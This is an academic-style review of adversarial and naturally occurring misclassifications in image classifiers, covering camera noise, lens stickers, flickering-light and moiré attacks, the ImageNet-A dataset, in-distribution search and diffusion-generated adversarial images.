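The learned filter's weights add up to 0.10, so areas of even colour change little, much as they do with CiPer. Along a straight vertical edge, only the column totals matter (−0.25, 0.61 and −0.26). CiPer-P with a 3 × 3 average and φ = 1 has column totals of −0.33, 0.67 and −0.33, so the learned filter sharpens straight edges in almost the same way. CiPer-P makes a single bright speck brighter, but the learned filter darkens it and brightens the pixels above, below and beside it. The learned filter therefore combines sharpening with a kind of blurring, which neither version of CiPer can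 do alone.

Filters with so few weights can encode little that is specific to one network, and they transfer well to others. At 20 decibels, a 3 × 3 filter learned on one network achieved 69% to 102% of the success of the filter learned on the victim network. The figure above 100% probably comes from a slight difference in strength. At 30 decibels, the range was 50% to 102%.

In *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters*, Shamsabadi, Oh and Cavallaro (2020) instead trained a neural network to imitate a familiar photo filter while misleading the classifier. One of their three target filters enhances detail, much like the sharpening in CiPer-P. The other two change brightness using logarithmic and gamma curves. Their attack steers the classifier away from labels related to the correct one, so mistaking one breed of dog for another does not count as a success.

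The learned filters of Warnecke and Rieck have no such rule, and the wrong labels they cause are far from random. When a 5 × 5 filter attacked ResNet-50 at 30 decibels, 39.1% of the successful attacks produced the label "window screen", followed by "strainer" at 1.6% and "spider web" at 1.0%. The filter probably leaves a faint mesh over the picture, which people overlook but the classifier labels as the subject.

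## What errors does the camera itself cause, by accident or under attack?

A camera's own noise can change a classifier's output without CiPer's step of extracting the noise and adding it back. In *Really natural adversarial examples*, Pedraza, Deniz and Bueno (2021) filmed motionless objects with a fixed camera and found that the labels changed from frame to frame. An attacker can also cause errors through the camera by putting something on its lens, controlling the light or tampering with its data.

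### Errors between frames that look identical

One test used a microscope and a network trained to find and name diatoms, a kind of alga that biologists count to judge water quality. Of 90 frames of one specimen, the network got 33 wrong, mistaking a *Cymbella* for a *Cocconeis*. The paper reports a 63% success rate for the natural errors, but that is the share of frames the network got right, and the error rate is 37%.

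The other tests used a webcam and Xception, a network trained on ImageNet. Xception labelled a ballpoint pen "revolver" in 60 of 100 frames. It sometimes labelled a whistle as a cup or a screw. With a second model of webcam, it mislabelled a pen in nearly half the frames.

These figures are not base rates, because Pedraza and colleagues watched the classifier's output live and moved the object until the label began to flicker before they recorded any frames. They also searched the microscope's field of view by hand for suitable spots. The 100 frames in each webcam test show one object in one position, so they are not 100 independent trials. The tests prove that camera noise alone can flip a label when a picture is already close to the edge of a category, but they do not measure how often ordinary photographs are that close.

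### Why random noise has to be larger than optimised noise

Pedraza and colleagues also ran standard attacks on correctly classified frames and compared the size of the changes. The table gives the ℓ2 distance for the misread frames and for three optimised attacks:

| Set-up | Camera noise | HopSkipJump | Carlini–Wagner | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diatom under microscope | 6.80 | 2.07 | – | – |
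| Pen, first position | 3.89 | 2.27 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Pen, second position | 3.97 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Whistle | 2.65 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Pen, second webcam | 3.09 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Camera noise is 1.7 to 5.8 times as large as adversarial noise in every row, which matches the paper's abstract. One sentence in the paper's discussion of the difference images says that the adversarial noise is larger "as extracted from metrics", but this is probably a mistake, because the metrics do not support it.

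There is a geometrical reason to expect camera noise to be larger, which Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, set out. Suppose that a flat boundary separates the images a classifier gets right from those it gets wrong, and that a clean image lies at a distance d from it. Gaussian noise adds an independent random number, with standard deviation σ, to every pixel value. Most of that noise runs parallel to the boundary and has no effect on the label. The part that points straight at the boundary follows a bell curve with the same standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. The label changes when that part exceeds d, so if the error rate is μ,

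d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ).

Here Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction μ of the area to its left. For an error rate of 1% it is −2.33, so if σ is 0.1 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, the boundary is 0.23 away.

The noise has a typical length of σ√n, where n is the number of pixel values. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, that is about 39, or 167 times the distance to the boundary. An optimised change can go straight to the boundary, so it needs a length of only 0.23.

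The formula also helps explain the flickering labels. An error rate of 37%, as in the microscope test, implies that the boundary is only 0.34σ from the noise-free image, about a third of the typical noise on one pixel value. If more than half the frames are wrong, as with the pen, the noise-free image must itself be on the wrong side of the boundary. Under this simple model, the classifier would label that view of the pen "revolver" even without noise, and adding noise occasionally produces the correct label.

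Ford and colleagues found that the formula works well for most test images on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, even though real boundaries are not flat. For example, a network labelled a panda image "miniature poodle" in 0.1% of trials when noise with σ = 0.08 was added. The formula predicts a boundary about 0.25 away, and an attack aimed at that label found an error at 0.19. Another attack, which could target any wrong label, found an error at only 0.024, so an estimate based on one wrong label can miss a much closer error. The formula was least accurate for the adversarially trained network, whose boundaries were farther away than predicted.

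For images that already contain Gaussian noise, a theorem limits the distance to the nearest error without assuming that the error region has a flat boundary. If the noise has standard deviation σ and causes errors at a rate μ below one half, at least half of the noisy copies of an image lie within −σ Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A flat boundary is the best case for the classifier. A network that makes some errors under large random noise must therefore have errors very close to many noisy images. The theorem does not apply exactly to photographs, because camera noise is neither uniform nor independent from pixel to pixel.

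On this account, camera noise in the flickering videos should have been hundreds of times longer than the smallest optimised change, but it was only two to six times longer. The attacks probably stopped well before finding the smallest change, since Pedraza and colleagues limited them to 100 steps. Rounding may also have limited how small the changes could be. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, rounding a 299 by 299 colour image to the nearest of 256 levels produces a distance of about 0.59, not far below the 0.67 to 0.71 for Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool.

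File compression, a later step in most cameras, can also cause errors. Ford and colleagues tested Inception-v3 networks on noisy ImageNet pictures, before and after JPEG compression. Under the strongest noise, the accuracy of a network trained on noisy pictures was 57% before compression and only 10% after, although people can hardly see the difference. Averaged over five noise strengths, its accuracy fell from 67.5% to 40.3%, while an ordinary network's fell only from 40.3% to 36.6%. The noise-trained network had probably learned to ignore noise that is independent from pixel to pixel, and compression removes that independence.

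### Dots on the lens

An attacker who can touch the camera can make it add the same pattern to every picture. Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, printed small solid dots on transparent film with an office laser printer and placed the film over a lens. The dots are too close to be in focus, so each one appears as a large, faint, blurred spot. Below a certain size, a smaller dot produces a fainter spot but not a narrower one, so the attacker cannot draw fine patterns.

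Each spot mixes its own colour γ into the scene:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × γ,

where α is highest at the centre and fades towards the edge. With α = 0.3 and a pure blue dot, the lemon's peel changes from 240, 210 and 40 to about 168, 147 and 105, a greyish brown. The red value has moved by 72 steps, when the usual limit for optimised noise is four.

Li and colleagues photographed 50 real dots to learn which spots they could produce. They then searched a grid of 45 by 45 positions and ten printable colours for the arrangement of six dots that best turned one category into another. The search used full access to the victim model, a ResNet-50, and the sticker had to work for every view of the object. For each of five stickers, they filmed 1,000 frames from different angles and distances:

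| Object | Label the attacker wanted | Frames with that label | Frames labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard | Mouse | 54.8% | 27.1% |
| Keyboard | Space bar | 52.2% | 32.0% |
| Street sign | Guitar pick | 60.5% | 19.4% |
| Street sign | Envelope | 52.5% | 22.2% |
| Coffee mug | Candle | 42.7% | 33.0% |

The 49.6% in the paper's abstract is a separate result from simulating ten dots on ImageNet pictures. The videos include no comparison without a sticker, so awkward angles may have caused some of the errors. But awkward angles cannot explain why the attacker's chosen label was the most common one each time.

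As with colour attacks, giving the attacker more freedom makes the attack more successful but less plausible. When Li and colleagues let the computer choose dots of any colour, size and opacity, the classifier labelled 83% of street signs as projectors, but the attack used bright, opaque dots that no printed film could produce. A viewer who looks for the six-dot patterns can see them, but would probably take them for dust.

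### Flickering light and the rolling shutter

Most phones and many cars have a camera sensor with a "rolling shutter", which records a picture one row at a time from top to bottom. If the light flickers during this process, different rows record different light, and the picture has horizontal stripes. People nearby see steady light because the flicker is too fast for the eye.

Sayles, Hooda and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Perturbations*, used this to attack a classifier with coloured LEDs. The intensity at column x and row y of the picture is

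I(x, y) = I_amb(x, y) + I_sig(x, y) × g(y).

The first term is the scene under the room's ordinary light, and I_sig is the scene lit by the attacker's lamp alone at full power. The factor g(y) is the lamp's average brightness, from 0 to 1, while the sensor exposes row y. The attacker can choose a different g for each colour, but each value applies to a whole row, so the lamp can only add stripes. The attacker does not know where in the flicker the camera will start a picture, so they optimise the sequence to work from any starting point, as well as from different viewpoints.

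A short exposure is essential. The phone in the experiment, a Samsung Galaxy S7, moves on to the next row every 10 microseconds. At an exposure of 1/2000 of a second, each row collects light for 500 microseconds, so the lamp's changes blur over about 50 of the picture's 3,024 rows. At 1/250 of a second, they blur over 400 rows, or 13% of the picture's height, and fine stripes disappear.

The attack made a ResNet-101 label a coffee mug "perfume" in 84% of 167 photographs at 1/2000 of a second and in 72% of 194 photographs at 1/750. It stopped working at exposures longer than 1/250 of a second. The attacker also cannot choose just any label. Even among wrong labels that Sayles and colleagues selected because stripes could plausibly produce them, success in simulation ranged from 99% for turning a mug into perfume to 35% for turning a rifle into binoculars.

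A moving car presents two more problems. If the lamp's sequence lasts 30 milliseconds but the camera takes a picture every 33 milliseconds, each frame starts 3 milliseconds further into the sequence, and the stripes roll across the sign. A pause of 3 milliseconds after each repetition keeps them still. The sign also grows and moves within the picture as the car approaches, so the stripes have to follow it.

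Guo, Wu and colleagues solved both problems with a system called GhostStripe (*Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles*, 2024). A roadside laser rangefinder measures the distance to the car, and a controller adjusts the timing of LEDs that light a stop sign. They tested it with a camera model from the hardware reference design of Apollo, Baidu's self-driving project, and the car drove at about 10 km/h in ordinary daylight.

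When the attacker had full knowledge of the classifier, the basic version of the attack caused errors in 81.5% of frames on average, but the attacker could not choose which wrong label appeared. A second version made the classifier output "priority road", roughly the opposite of "stop", in 83.2% of frames. For this version, the attacker has to know exactly when each frame begins. Guo and colleagues got that timing from a sensor clipped to the camera's power wire, which they suggest a dishonest mechanic could fit. Flickering light without timing control still caused errors in 54.5% of frames, but the wrong labels kept changing, which a car's software could detect.

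The attack is weaker in bright light and at a distance. Its success also depends on the sign. In a stationary test, the basic version caused errors in 89.8% of frames for a stop sign and 54.8% for a yield sign. It caused no errors for the yield sign when the attacker could not see inside the classifier.

### Patterns from photographed screens

Two fine grids laid over each other produce broad bands, known as moiré. If one grid has 100 lines and the other has 103 across the same width, the lines coincide and separate three times, which makes three bands. A photograph of a screen overlays the screen's grid of pixels on the sensor's. The sensor measures red, green and blue at different points, so the bands are often coloured. Striped shirts and curtains can produce moiré too.

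Niu, Guo and Wang (2021), in *Moiré Attack (MA)*, simulated photographing a screen. Their program splits a picture into the screen's coloured dots, rotates it, samples it through a camera's colour filters, adds sensor noise and rebuilds the colours. The attack optimises the sensor noise to fool Inception-v3 instead of drawing it at random. With noise of at most four steps per reading, it fooled the network on all 5,000 test pictures and produced a chosen label, "hen", on 97% of them. Rotating and dimming the pictures caused errors on only 16%.

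The comparison lacks an important control, the same moiré pattern with ordinary random noise, so it can't show how much the moiré contributes. The pictures also fooled five other networks 93% to 98% of the time, whereas BIM, an attack that adds optimised noise directly to the picture, managed 17% to 23%. This suggests that the moiré contributes a lot, because noise tuned to one network rarely works so well on others, while a distorted picture can confuse them all.

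Nobody in front of a camera can control the noise in its sensor, and Niu and colleagues acknowledge that the version with a chosen label may be difficult in practice. The 100% figure comes from a simulation. They also photographed four kinds of display with three cameras, and some of the photographs fooled a network. Photographed screens are therefore a plausible source of accidental errors, but the paper gives no error rate.

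### Attacks on one camera's processor

Two cameras can turn the same raw readings into different pictures because their image signal processors differ. Suppose an attacker adds a pattern to the raw readings that alternates between +6 and −6 from one pixel to the next. A processor that averages each pixel with its two neighbours shrinks the pattern to a strength of 2. A processor that sharpens the image by adding to each pixel its difference from that average enlarges the pattern to 14. The same tampering could therefore fool a classifier that receives images from the second processor but not one that receives them from the first.

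Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021), in *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, built attacks of this kind against four processors, of which two were real chips (one by ARM and one by Movidius) and two were simple programs. The chips' inner workings are secret, so the attack first trains a neural network to imitate each one. It then uses that network's gradients to find a faint change to the raw data that produces a chosen wrong label with one processor but does not change the labels with the other three.

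The same ResNet-101 classified the pictures from every processor. The attack succeeded on 92% to 98% of pictures from the chosen processor and caused errors on fewer than 5% of those from any other. When it was not designed to avoid errors with the other processors, it transferred to them in 15% to 94% of cases. A classifier's apparent robustness can thus depend on the camera that takes the pictures. One possible defence is to process the raw data again in a different way.

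The attacker must alter the raw data between the sensor and the processor, and anyone with that much access could probably do worse things more easily. Phan and colleagues also made a version that needs no access to the camera. They altered the picture on a monitor so that it would fool a camera with one particular lens. This worked in 90% of cases, and fewer than 10% of the pictures fooled a camera with the other lens they tested. But the monitor filled the camera's view, which would seldom happen by chance.

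The attacks differ both in the access they require and in how ordinary their traces look:

| Attack | What the attacker has to control | Similar marks in ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Dots on the lens | The lens itself | Dust and smears |
| Flickering light | A lamp near the object, and for a chosen label on a moving car also the camera's power wire | Stripes under some mains-powered lamps at short exposures |
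| Moiré with optimised noise | The sensor's readings | Coloured bands on screens and fabrics |
| Change tuned to one processor | The raw data inside the camera | Faint noise |
| Change tuned to one lens | A screen in front of the camera | Faint noise on a displayed picture |

### Real cars and phones

There is much less evidence from complete vehicles than from cameras and classifiers. In *SoK*, a survey of camera security in self-driving cars, Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024) rated 38 attacks under ISO 21434, the car industry's cybersecurity standard. They scored each attack from 1 to 4 for possible impact and from 1 to 4 for feasibility, multiplied the two scores and rescaled the result to a risk between 1 and 5. The rolling-shutter attack by Sayles and colleagues and the moiré attack both scored 4, which counts as high, and the attack on image signal processors scored 3.

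These ratings combine a measured effect on a classifier with a judgement about what might happen on the road. The rolling-shutter attack scores highly because of its possible impact, even though Kühr and colleagues say it has a range of under half a metre and needs purpose-built equipment. They rate the moiré attack as needing only standard equipment and no knowledge of the system. This rating fits an accidental pattern from a screen, but not the optimised version, which uses the classifier's gradients. They also criticise security research for testing on smartphones and semi-professional cameras, since car cameras often have different colour filters and combine several exposures into one picture.

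The rolling-shutter attack suits cars better than phones because it needs short exposures. Guo and colleagues point out that a moving car usually needs exposures shorter than 1/500 of a second to avoid blur, and the attack works in that range. Sayles and colleagues imagine a hacked smart bulb in a dim room, but a phone or doorbell camera normally lengthens its exposure in dim light, and the attack fails at exposures longer than 1/250 of a second. The attack would probably need a lamp bright enough on its own to make the camera shorten its exposure.

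A wrong label also has to get through the rest of the car's software to affect its driving. *SoK* (2025), another survey with the same short title, traces attacks through to driving decisions. For printed patches that change an object's label, it lists persistence over successive frames as a condition for a planning error. Guo and colleagues designed GhostStripe to meet that condition but did not test it on a full driving system, because they knew of no public one that acts on traffic signs.

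Laboratory success rates may overstate how well attacks work on commercial products. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested published physical attacks on commercial sign-recognition systems. Some worked every time against particular functions, but they did not generalise, and overall success was much lower than expected. One likely reason is that many of these systems store a sign's location once they have recognised it. This could also make GhostStripe less effective, since the sign was still recognised correctly in about 22% of frames when it first came into view. Guo and colleagues instead expect that later readings may overwrite earlier ones. Which of these happens may vary between cars.

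Recent attacks use radio-frequency interference instead of a lamp or a sticker. Cables and circuits pick up electromagnetic signals, so a transmitter can corrupt the readings on their way from the sensor to the processor. *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2025) reports that this interference can produce coloured bands that impair several object detectors and that the image signal processor does not remove. According to *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2026), the attacker needs no line of sight, can disturb several cameras at once and currently faces no effective defence. Range may be the main obstacle. Kühr and colleagues list an earlier electromagnetic attack, on an older type of sensor, as working within one metre and requiring purpose-built equipment.

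## What is a statistically natural adversary, and how is one found or generated?

Statistically natural adversaries are misclassified images that are, or could plausibly be, unaltered photographs, like the lemon on the tennis court. Researchers have obtained them by searching real photographs for ones a classifier gets wrong, by searching a distribution whose limits they set, and by guiding an image generator towards images the classifier misclassifies.

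### Building ImageNet-A

Hendrycks and colleagues made ImageNet-A by collecting photographs and discarding those that a ResNet-50 classified correctly. They began with 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet categories, chosen so that confusing any two would be a serious mistake. Mistaking a Persian cat for a candle, for example, is stronger evidence of a fault than mistaking a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier. They left out rare categories, those whose appearance had changed since 2012 (such as the iPod), and those that tend to appear together, such as "bee" and "honeycomb".

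They downloaded photographs from iNaturalist, a website where people post and label wildlife pictures, and from Flickr and the search engine DuckDuckGo. The filtering went as follows:

1. Two versions of ResNet-50 classify ten crops of each photograph. If they get any crop right, the photograph goes.
2. It also goes if either network gives the correct label a score above 15%.
3. Each confusion, such as a lynx labelled "Persian cat", may appear at most 15 times.
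4. Graduate students look through the remaining photographs and pick clear ones that show a single category.

The search for dragonfly images started with 81,413 photographs. A basic filter left 8,925, and the shortlist had 1,452. Only 80 of these were chosen, though hundreds more could have been.

ImageNet-A's 15% rule removes many near misses, so the dataset is weighted towards photographs that the network gets badly wrong. Rozsa and colleagues, by contrast, used the word "natural" only for near misses that a faint change to the image could correct. The flickering labels in the webcam tests were also borderline errors.

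### Transfer, then and now

ResNet-50 does badly on ImageNet-A by construction, so the scores of other networks are more informative. DenseNet-121 labelled about 2% of the photographs correctly, while ordinary classifiers usually score above 90% on normal ImageNet pictures of the same 200 categories. If the two networks made unrelated mistakes, DenseNet-121 would have got about nine in ten of these photographs right, so its mistakes must overlap heavily with those of ResNet-50.

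Larger networks did somewhat better in the original tests:

| Network family | Smaller version | Larger version |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet (34 and 152 layers) | 1.9% | 6.1% |
| ResNeXt (50 and 101 layers) | 1.3% | 7.3% |
| DualPathNetwork (68 and 98 layers) | 3.6% | 9.4% |

These figures are now out of date. In an audit of 22 vision-language models, *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* found that SigLIP2, a recent family trained on captioned images from the web, was the most robust overall. Versions of CLIP fine-tuned to resist optimised noise scored 34.2% on ImageNet-A, which was lower than ordinary CLIP but many times the scores of the original networks. The same audit reports human accuracy of about 90%.

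Some of this progress may come from better recognition and some from how the set was made. The filter selected photographs that exposed ResNet-50's weaknesses, and a model with a different design and training data should share fewer of those weaknesses. The photographs were also public, so some may have ended up in the web collections that newer models learn from.

### Why the set is hard but not typical

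A classifier's score on ImageNet-A cannot be used to estimate how often it errs in use. Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded 81,413 photographs for the dragonfly class and kept 80 in the final selection, about one in a thousand. A network could fail on all 80 and still do well on the other 81,333.

The mix of errors is also atypical. Capping each confusion at 15 makes common mistakes look rarer than they are, and rare mistakes more common. The usual ImageNet test is biased the other way, towards easy images, since its pictures tend to be simple, clear close-ups. The error rate on holiday photographs probably lies between the rates on the two test sets.

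The filter also affects which spurious cues remain. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the photographs in their published abstract as having "limited spurious cues", yet in their earlier text they attribute many of the errors to misleading backgrounds. Both can be true, because ImageNet-A has few cues that point to the right answer by accident but can have many that point to a wrong one. For example, a network that has learned to associate feeders with hummingbirds will easily classify a hummingbird beside a feeder, so the filter removes that picture. A picture of some other animal beside the same feeder can stay.

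### Background and clutter

After looking at tens of thousands of candidate photographs, Hendrycks and colleagues listed associations that seemed to mislead the networks, such as wood with nails, snow with shovels, and leafy branches with capuchin monkeys. One network labelled a candle "jack-o'-lantern" with 99.94% confidence, although the picture contained no pumpkin or carved face. Such examples suggest causes, but they do not measure how often each cause operates.

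Collins and colleagues mapped which pixels in three ImageNet-A photographs most affected ResNet-50's score for the wrong label. For a school bus labelled "snowplow", these pixels were around the bus and the snowbanks beside the road. For a snail labelled "cockroach", they were on the snail and its shadow.

Removing backgrounds gives the most direct evidence of their effect. In *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) suspected that large, cluttered or unusual backgrounds made ImageNet-A difficult. They built object detectors, which locate objects as well as name them, on top of existing classifiers. The detectors were much more accurate than the classifiers alone, and the one based on EfficientNet-B7 reached 53.95% accuracy.

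They then cropped the objects by hand to make a new collection, ImageNet-A-Plus. Classifiers still did much worse than people on the cropped pictures, so clutter explains only part of the difficulty.

Even that part is hard to measure, because cropping removes the background and enlarges the object at the same time. If a lemon is 50 pixels across in a picture 224 pixels wide, cropping tightly and enlarging the crop to the original size removes the tennis court but also makes the lemon more than four times as wide. A network might improve because the court is gone or because the lemon is bigger. Pasting the lemon at its original size onto a blank background would separate the two effects.

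*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* offers some support for the clutter explanation. In crowded ImageNet-A scenes, its maps of the image regions that influenced each model were diffuse for CLIP but more closely centred on the main object for SigLIP2. Switching off individual components of CLIP, called attention heads, did not reveal any that consistently caused the ImageNet-A errors.

Object detectors also make errors on natural images, apparently for a different reason. *Natural Adversarial Objects* (2021) reports an experiment that kept the object a detector was most confident about and replaced everything around it. The detector's scores changed little, on both hard photographs and an ordinary collection. The paper concludes that detectors rely too much on what is inside the box they draw, and so don't use the surroundings to rule out unlikely objects. Such a detector might never mistake a lemon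 for a tennis ball just because the lemon is on a tennis court, but it also could not use a kitchen table as a hint that the object is a lemon.

### Texture

In *Err on the Side of Texture*, Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024) attribute a network's errors on ImageNet-A to texture. They report that over 90% of the dataset's photographs contain a texture other than the one the network associates with the correct label.

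To find those associations, they showed a network generated pictures of 56 textures, such as "striped" or "fluffy", and recorded which object labels it gave them. For texture i and object j, the strength of the association is

TAVᵢⱼ = PTᵢⱼ × (1 − THᵢ) × POᵢⱼ × (1 − OHⱼ).

PTᵢⱼ is the share of pictures of texture i that the network labels as object j, and POᵢⱼ is the share of all texture pictures labelled j that show texture i. The entropy TH is high when a texture's labels are spread over many objects, and the entropy OH is high when an object's label goes to many textures. The score is therefore highest for an exclusive pair, such as stripes and zebras. Each texture gets a row of 1,000 scores, one per object.

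Hoak and colleagues decide which texture a photograph contains by comparing the network's 1,000 output scores for the photograph with each texture's row and choosing the closest match. This makes the main finding partly circular. If a network labels a snail "honeycomb" with 95% confidence, that score dominates the output, so the method assigns whichever texture is most strongly linked to honeycombs, whether or not the photograph contains that texture. That texture will seldom be the usual one for snails, so a misclassified photograph will nearly always appear to have the wrong texture.

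Choosing textures at random would also produce a high figure. If each object has one usual texture, a random choice among the 56 would be a different one about 98% of the time.

A test with people gives the method some independent support. Ten graduate students each viewed 200 photographs and chose which of four textures best matched each one. They agreed with the method 61% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Agreement was above 90% for "hairy" and "fluffy" but only 13% for "cobwebbed". The photographs came from the ordinary ImageNet validation set, and the method could be less reliable on ImageNet-A, where the network's output is wrong.

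Hendrycks and colleagues tried to make a network depend less on texture by training it on photographs repainted in the styles of artworks. Accuracy on ImageNet-A rose only from 1.31% to 2.09%. This small gain may suggest that texture is not the main cause of the network's errors there, but the training also cut accuracy on ordinary photographs from 89.2% to 65.9%, so the network may have become worse at recognising objects in general.

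### Searching inside a known distribution

Nobody can write down the distribution of real photographs, so whether an ImageNet-A picture belongs to it is open to argument. Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, avoided this problem by creating the distribution themselves. They rendered about half a million pictures of 3D models in 11 categories, choosing the camera and light settings at random from fixed ranges. Ten numbers describe the camera's position, aim, rotation and field of view, and eleven describe each of the one to four lights. Any picture rendered with settings inside those ranges belongs to the training distribution by construction, so an adversary found there is statistically natural in the strictest sense.

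CMA-Search starts from a picture that the network labels correctly and looks for a nearby setting that causes an error. It uses an evolution strategy, which tries a batch of settings, keeps the most promising and draws the next batch around them. The search needs no gradients, adds no noise to the picture and stays within the permitted ranges.

The table gives each network's accuracy on random pictures, followed by the share of correctly labelled pictures for which the search found an error:

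| Network | Accuracy | Error found by moving the camera | Error found by changing the light |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 75% | 71% | 42% |
| ResNet-18, pretrained | 76% | 58% | 36% |
| Anti-aliased network | 82% | 45% | 40% |
| Truly shift-invariant network | 80% | 53% | 25% |
| ViT | 58% | 85% | 65% |
| DeiT | 63% | 85% | 51% |
| DeiT, distilled | 64% | 86% | 55% |

The later abstract, for *In-distribution adversarial attacks on object recognition models using gradient-free search*, gives figures of "over 71%" for the camera and 42% for lighting, which match the results for the first ResNet-18. The camera changes that succeeded against that model averaged only 1.83% of the available range, and the lighting changes averaged 6.52%. A person who recognises the object before such a change would very probably recognise it afterwards.

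Madan and colleagues gave every object the same plain material and kept the background constant, so misleading scenery and surface texture cannot explain these errors.

The success rates measure how often a search finds an error, while the accuracy column measures how often a random picture causes one. ResNet-18 gets 25% of random pictures wrong. The search finds an error close to 71% of the pictures it gets right, so only about 22% of random pictures are both labelled correctly and free of a nearby error that the search can find.

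Finding this many nearby errors is less surprising when a network fails on a quarter of all pictures. Madan and colleagues found no clear pattern in the camera and light settings that caused failures. If errors are scattered throughout the range of settings, many correctly labelled pictures must have an error nearby, much as Ford and colleagues argued for random noise. The more accurate networks in the table tend to be harder to break, though not in exact order of accuracy.

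A simpler experiment used networks that were over 99% accurate at sorting lists of numbers into two categories. The numbers were all between −10 and 10 in one category and all between 20 and 40 in the other. Although the task is easy, CMA-Search found errors near almost every correctly labelled input until the training set became extremely large. Increasing the length of each list from 20 numbers to 100 raised the training data needed for robustness almost a hundredfold, and ten million training examples were not enough for lists of 500.

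Madan and colleagues attribute this to how close the data lie to the edge of their category. Suppose each number in an input has a 1% chance of being near an edge, meaning within 0.1 of −10 or 10. The chance that an input has at least one such number is 18% with 20 numbers, 63% with 100 and over 99% with 500. With 500 numbers, almost every input is near some edge, but there are so many edges and corners that the training examples miss most of them. A learned boundary can therefore cut off a corner without misclassifying any training example.

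In plots of the simple data, the errors lie in one continuous band near the edge, which fits this explanation. Madan and colleagues could not make such plots for the rendered objects, because nobody can say exactly where one kind of object ends and another begins. The evidence that the same mechanism causes the image errors is therefore much weaker than the evidence that those errors occur.

Madan and colleagues also tried the method on ImageNet photographs, using a model that estimates how a scene would look from a slightly different position. The search found errors by both ResNet-18 and CLIP. They acknowledge that these new views are only approximately within the distribution, and they left out some blurred ones.

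### Generating errors with a diffusion model

An image generator can produce candidates without a source photograph or a 3D model. Most recent methods use a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from pictures. It makes a new picture by starting with pure noise and removing a little at a time, guided by a written prompt.

Adding the gradient of the victim model or a surrogate at each step turns this into an attack, because it moves the picture towards a wrong label. Collins and colleagues call this adversarial classifier guidance. The problem they find is that pictures made with and without the gradient can look almost identical, so the method has in effect drawn a normal picture and added a faint optimised pattern.

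Their own method, NatADiff, tries to put visible features of the wrong category into the picture. To make a lemon that a classifier labels "tennis ball", it works as follows:

1. **Choose the wrong label.** The targeted version picks one at random. The "untargeted" version picks the category whose name is closest in meaning to the right one, as measured by CLIP.
2. **Steer towards both objects.** At every step, the diffusion model estimates the noise with no prompt, with the prompt "lemon" and with the prompt "tennis ball and lemon". NatADiff combines the three estimates, which draws the picture towards the overlap of the two categories.
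3. **Add the classifier's gradient.** After the early steps, NatADiff predicts the finished picture, applies several transformations to it and averages the surrogate's outputs. It then moves the picture in the direction that raises the "tennis ball" score. A faint pixel pattern rarely survives such transformations, so a visible feature has a better chance of raising the average.
4. **Resample.** During part of the process, NatADiff puts some noise back and repeats the step, with five passes in all. This gives the diffusion model a chance to repair damage caused by the steering.
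5. **Check the result.** If the surrogate does not give the wrong label, the method tries again with a stronger gradient, up to five times.

In symbols, the noise estimate that the method removes is

ε̂ = ε + (1 − μ)ω v₁ + μρ v₂ − sβg.

Here ε is the estimate without a prompt, v₁ is the change caused by the prompt "lemon", and v₂ is the change caused by the prompt "tennis ball and lemon". The vector g is the classifier's gradient scaled to length one, s is its strength, and β is the noise level at that step. Collins and colleagues set ω and ρ to 7.5 and μ to 0.2, so "lemon" gets a weight of 6 and "tennis ball and lemon" a weight of 1.5.

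A larger μ strengthens the attack but can make the image's intended label wrong. At high settings, some pictures contained both objects and others showed only the unintended one, so the classifier's label was correct.

Du, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defensive Adversarial CAPTCHA*, generate such misclassified images for the tests that websites use to keep out bots. A language model expands the category name into a fuller description, and gradients from several classifiers then steer the diffusion model. They report a success rate of nearly 99.4% against a classifier whose inner workings the method did not use.

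### NatADiff compared with recolouring

Collins and colleagues tested their images on nine classifiers and measured Fréchet distances to two reference collections. The table shows the results with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. DiffAttack and ACA use diffusion models to alter existing photographs, and Natural Color Fool recolours existing photographs with colours from real objects.

| Images | Fooled ResNet-50 | Average over nine models | Distance to ImageNet validation set | Distance to ImageNet-A |
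|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 5.3% | 5.7% | 58.0 | 94.7 |
| Natural Color Fool | 74.8% | 35.0% | 69.7 | 85.5 |
| DiffAttack | 92.5% | 47.2% | 64.1 | 76.8 |
| ACA | 78.8% | 52.9% | 65.0 | 77.9 |
| Classifier guidance, random label | 99.6% | 39.0% | 48.9 | 92.4 |
| Classifier guidance, similar label | 99.9% | 45.7% | 50.2 | 92.7 |
| NatADiff, targeted | 96.9% | 56.8% | 66.5 | 77.3 |
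| NatADiff, untargeted | 99.3% | 68.2% | 51.4 | 95.9 |

The averages include ResNet-50, the surrogate model. Without it, untargeted NatADiff succeeded 64.3% of the time over the other eight models and recolouring 30.0%, so the gap hardly changes.

The two methods start from very different baselines, however. Classifiers got 5.7% of the unaltered photographs wrong. The table has no matching figure for generated pictures without an attack, but in tests by Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues, an ordinary classifier disagreed with the intended label on 28% of unattacked generated pictures.

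A small run by Collins and colleagues points to a similar figure. With the gradient at its weakest, their 50 pictures fooled the surrogate, ResNet-50, 38% of the time and the eight models that played no part in the attack 26% to 38% of the time. If about 30% of the pictures would fool a classifier anyway, untargeted NatADiff adds about 38 percentage points and recolouring about 29. NatADiff would still be ahead, but by much less than the rates of 68.2% and 35.0% suggest.

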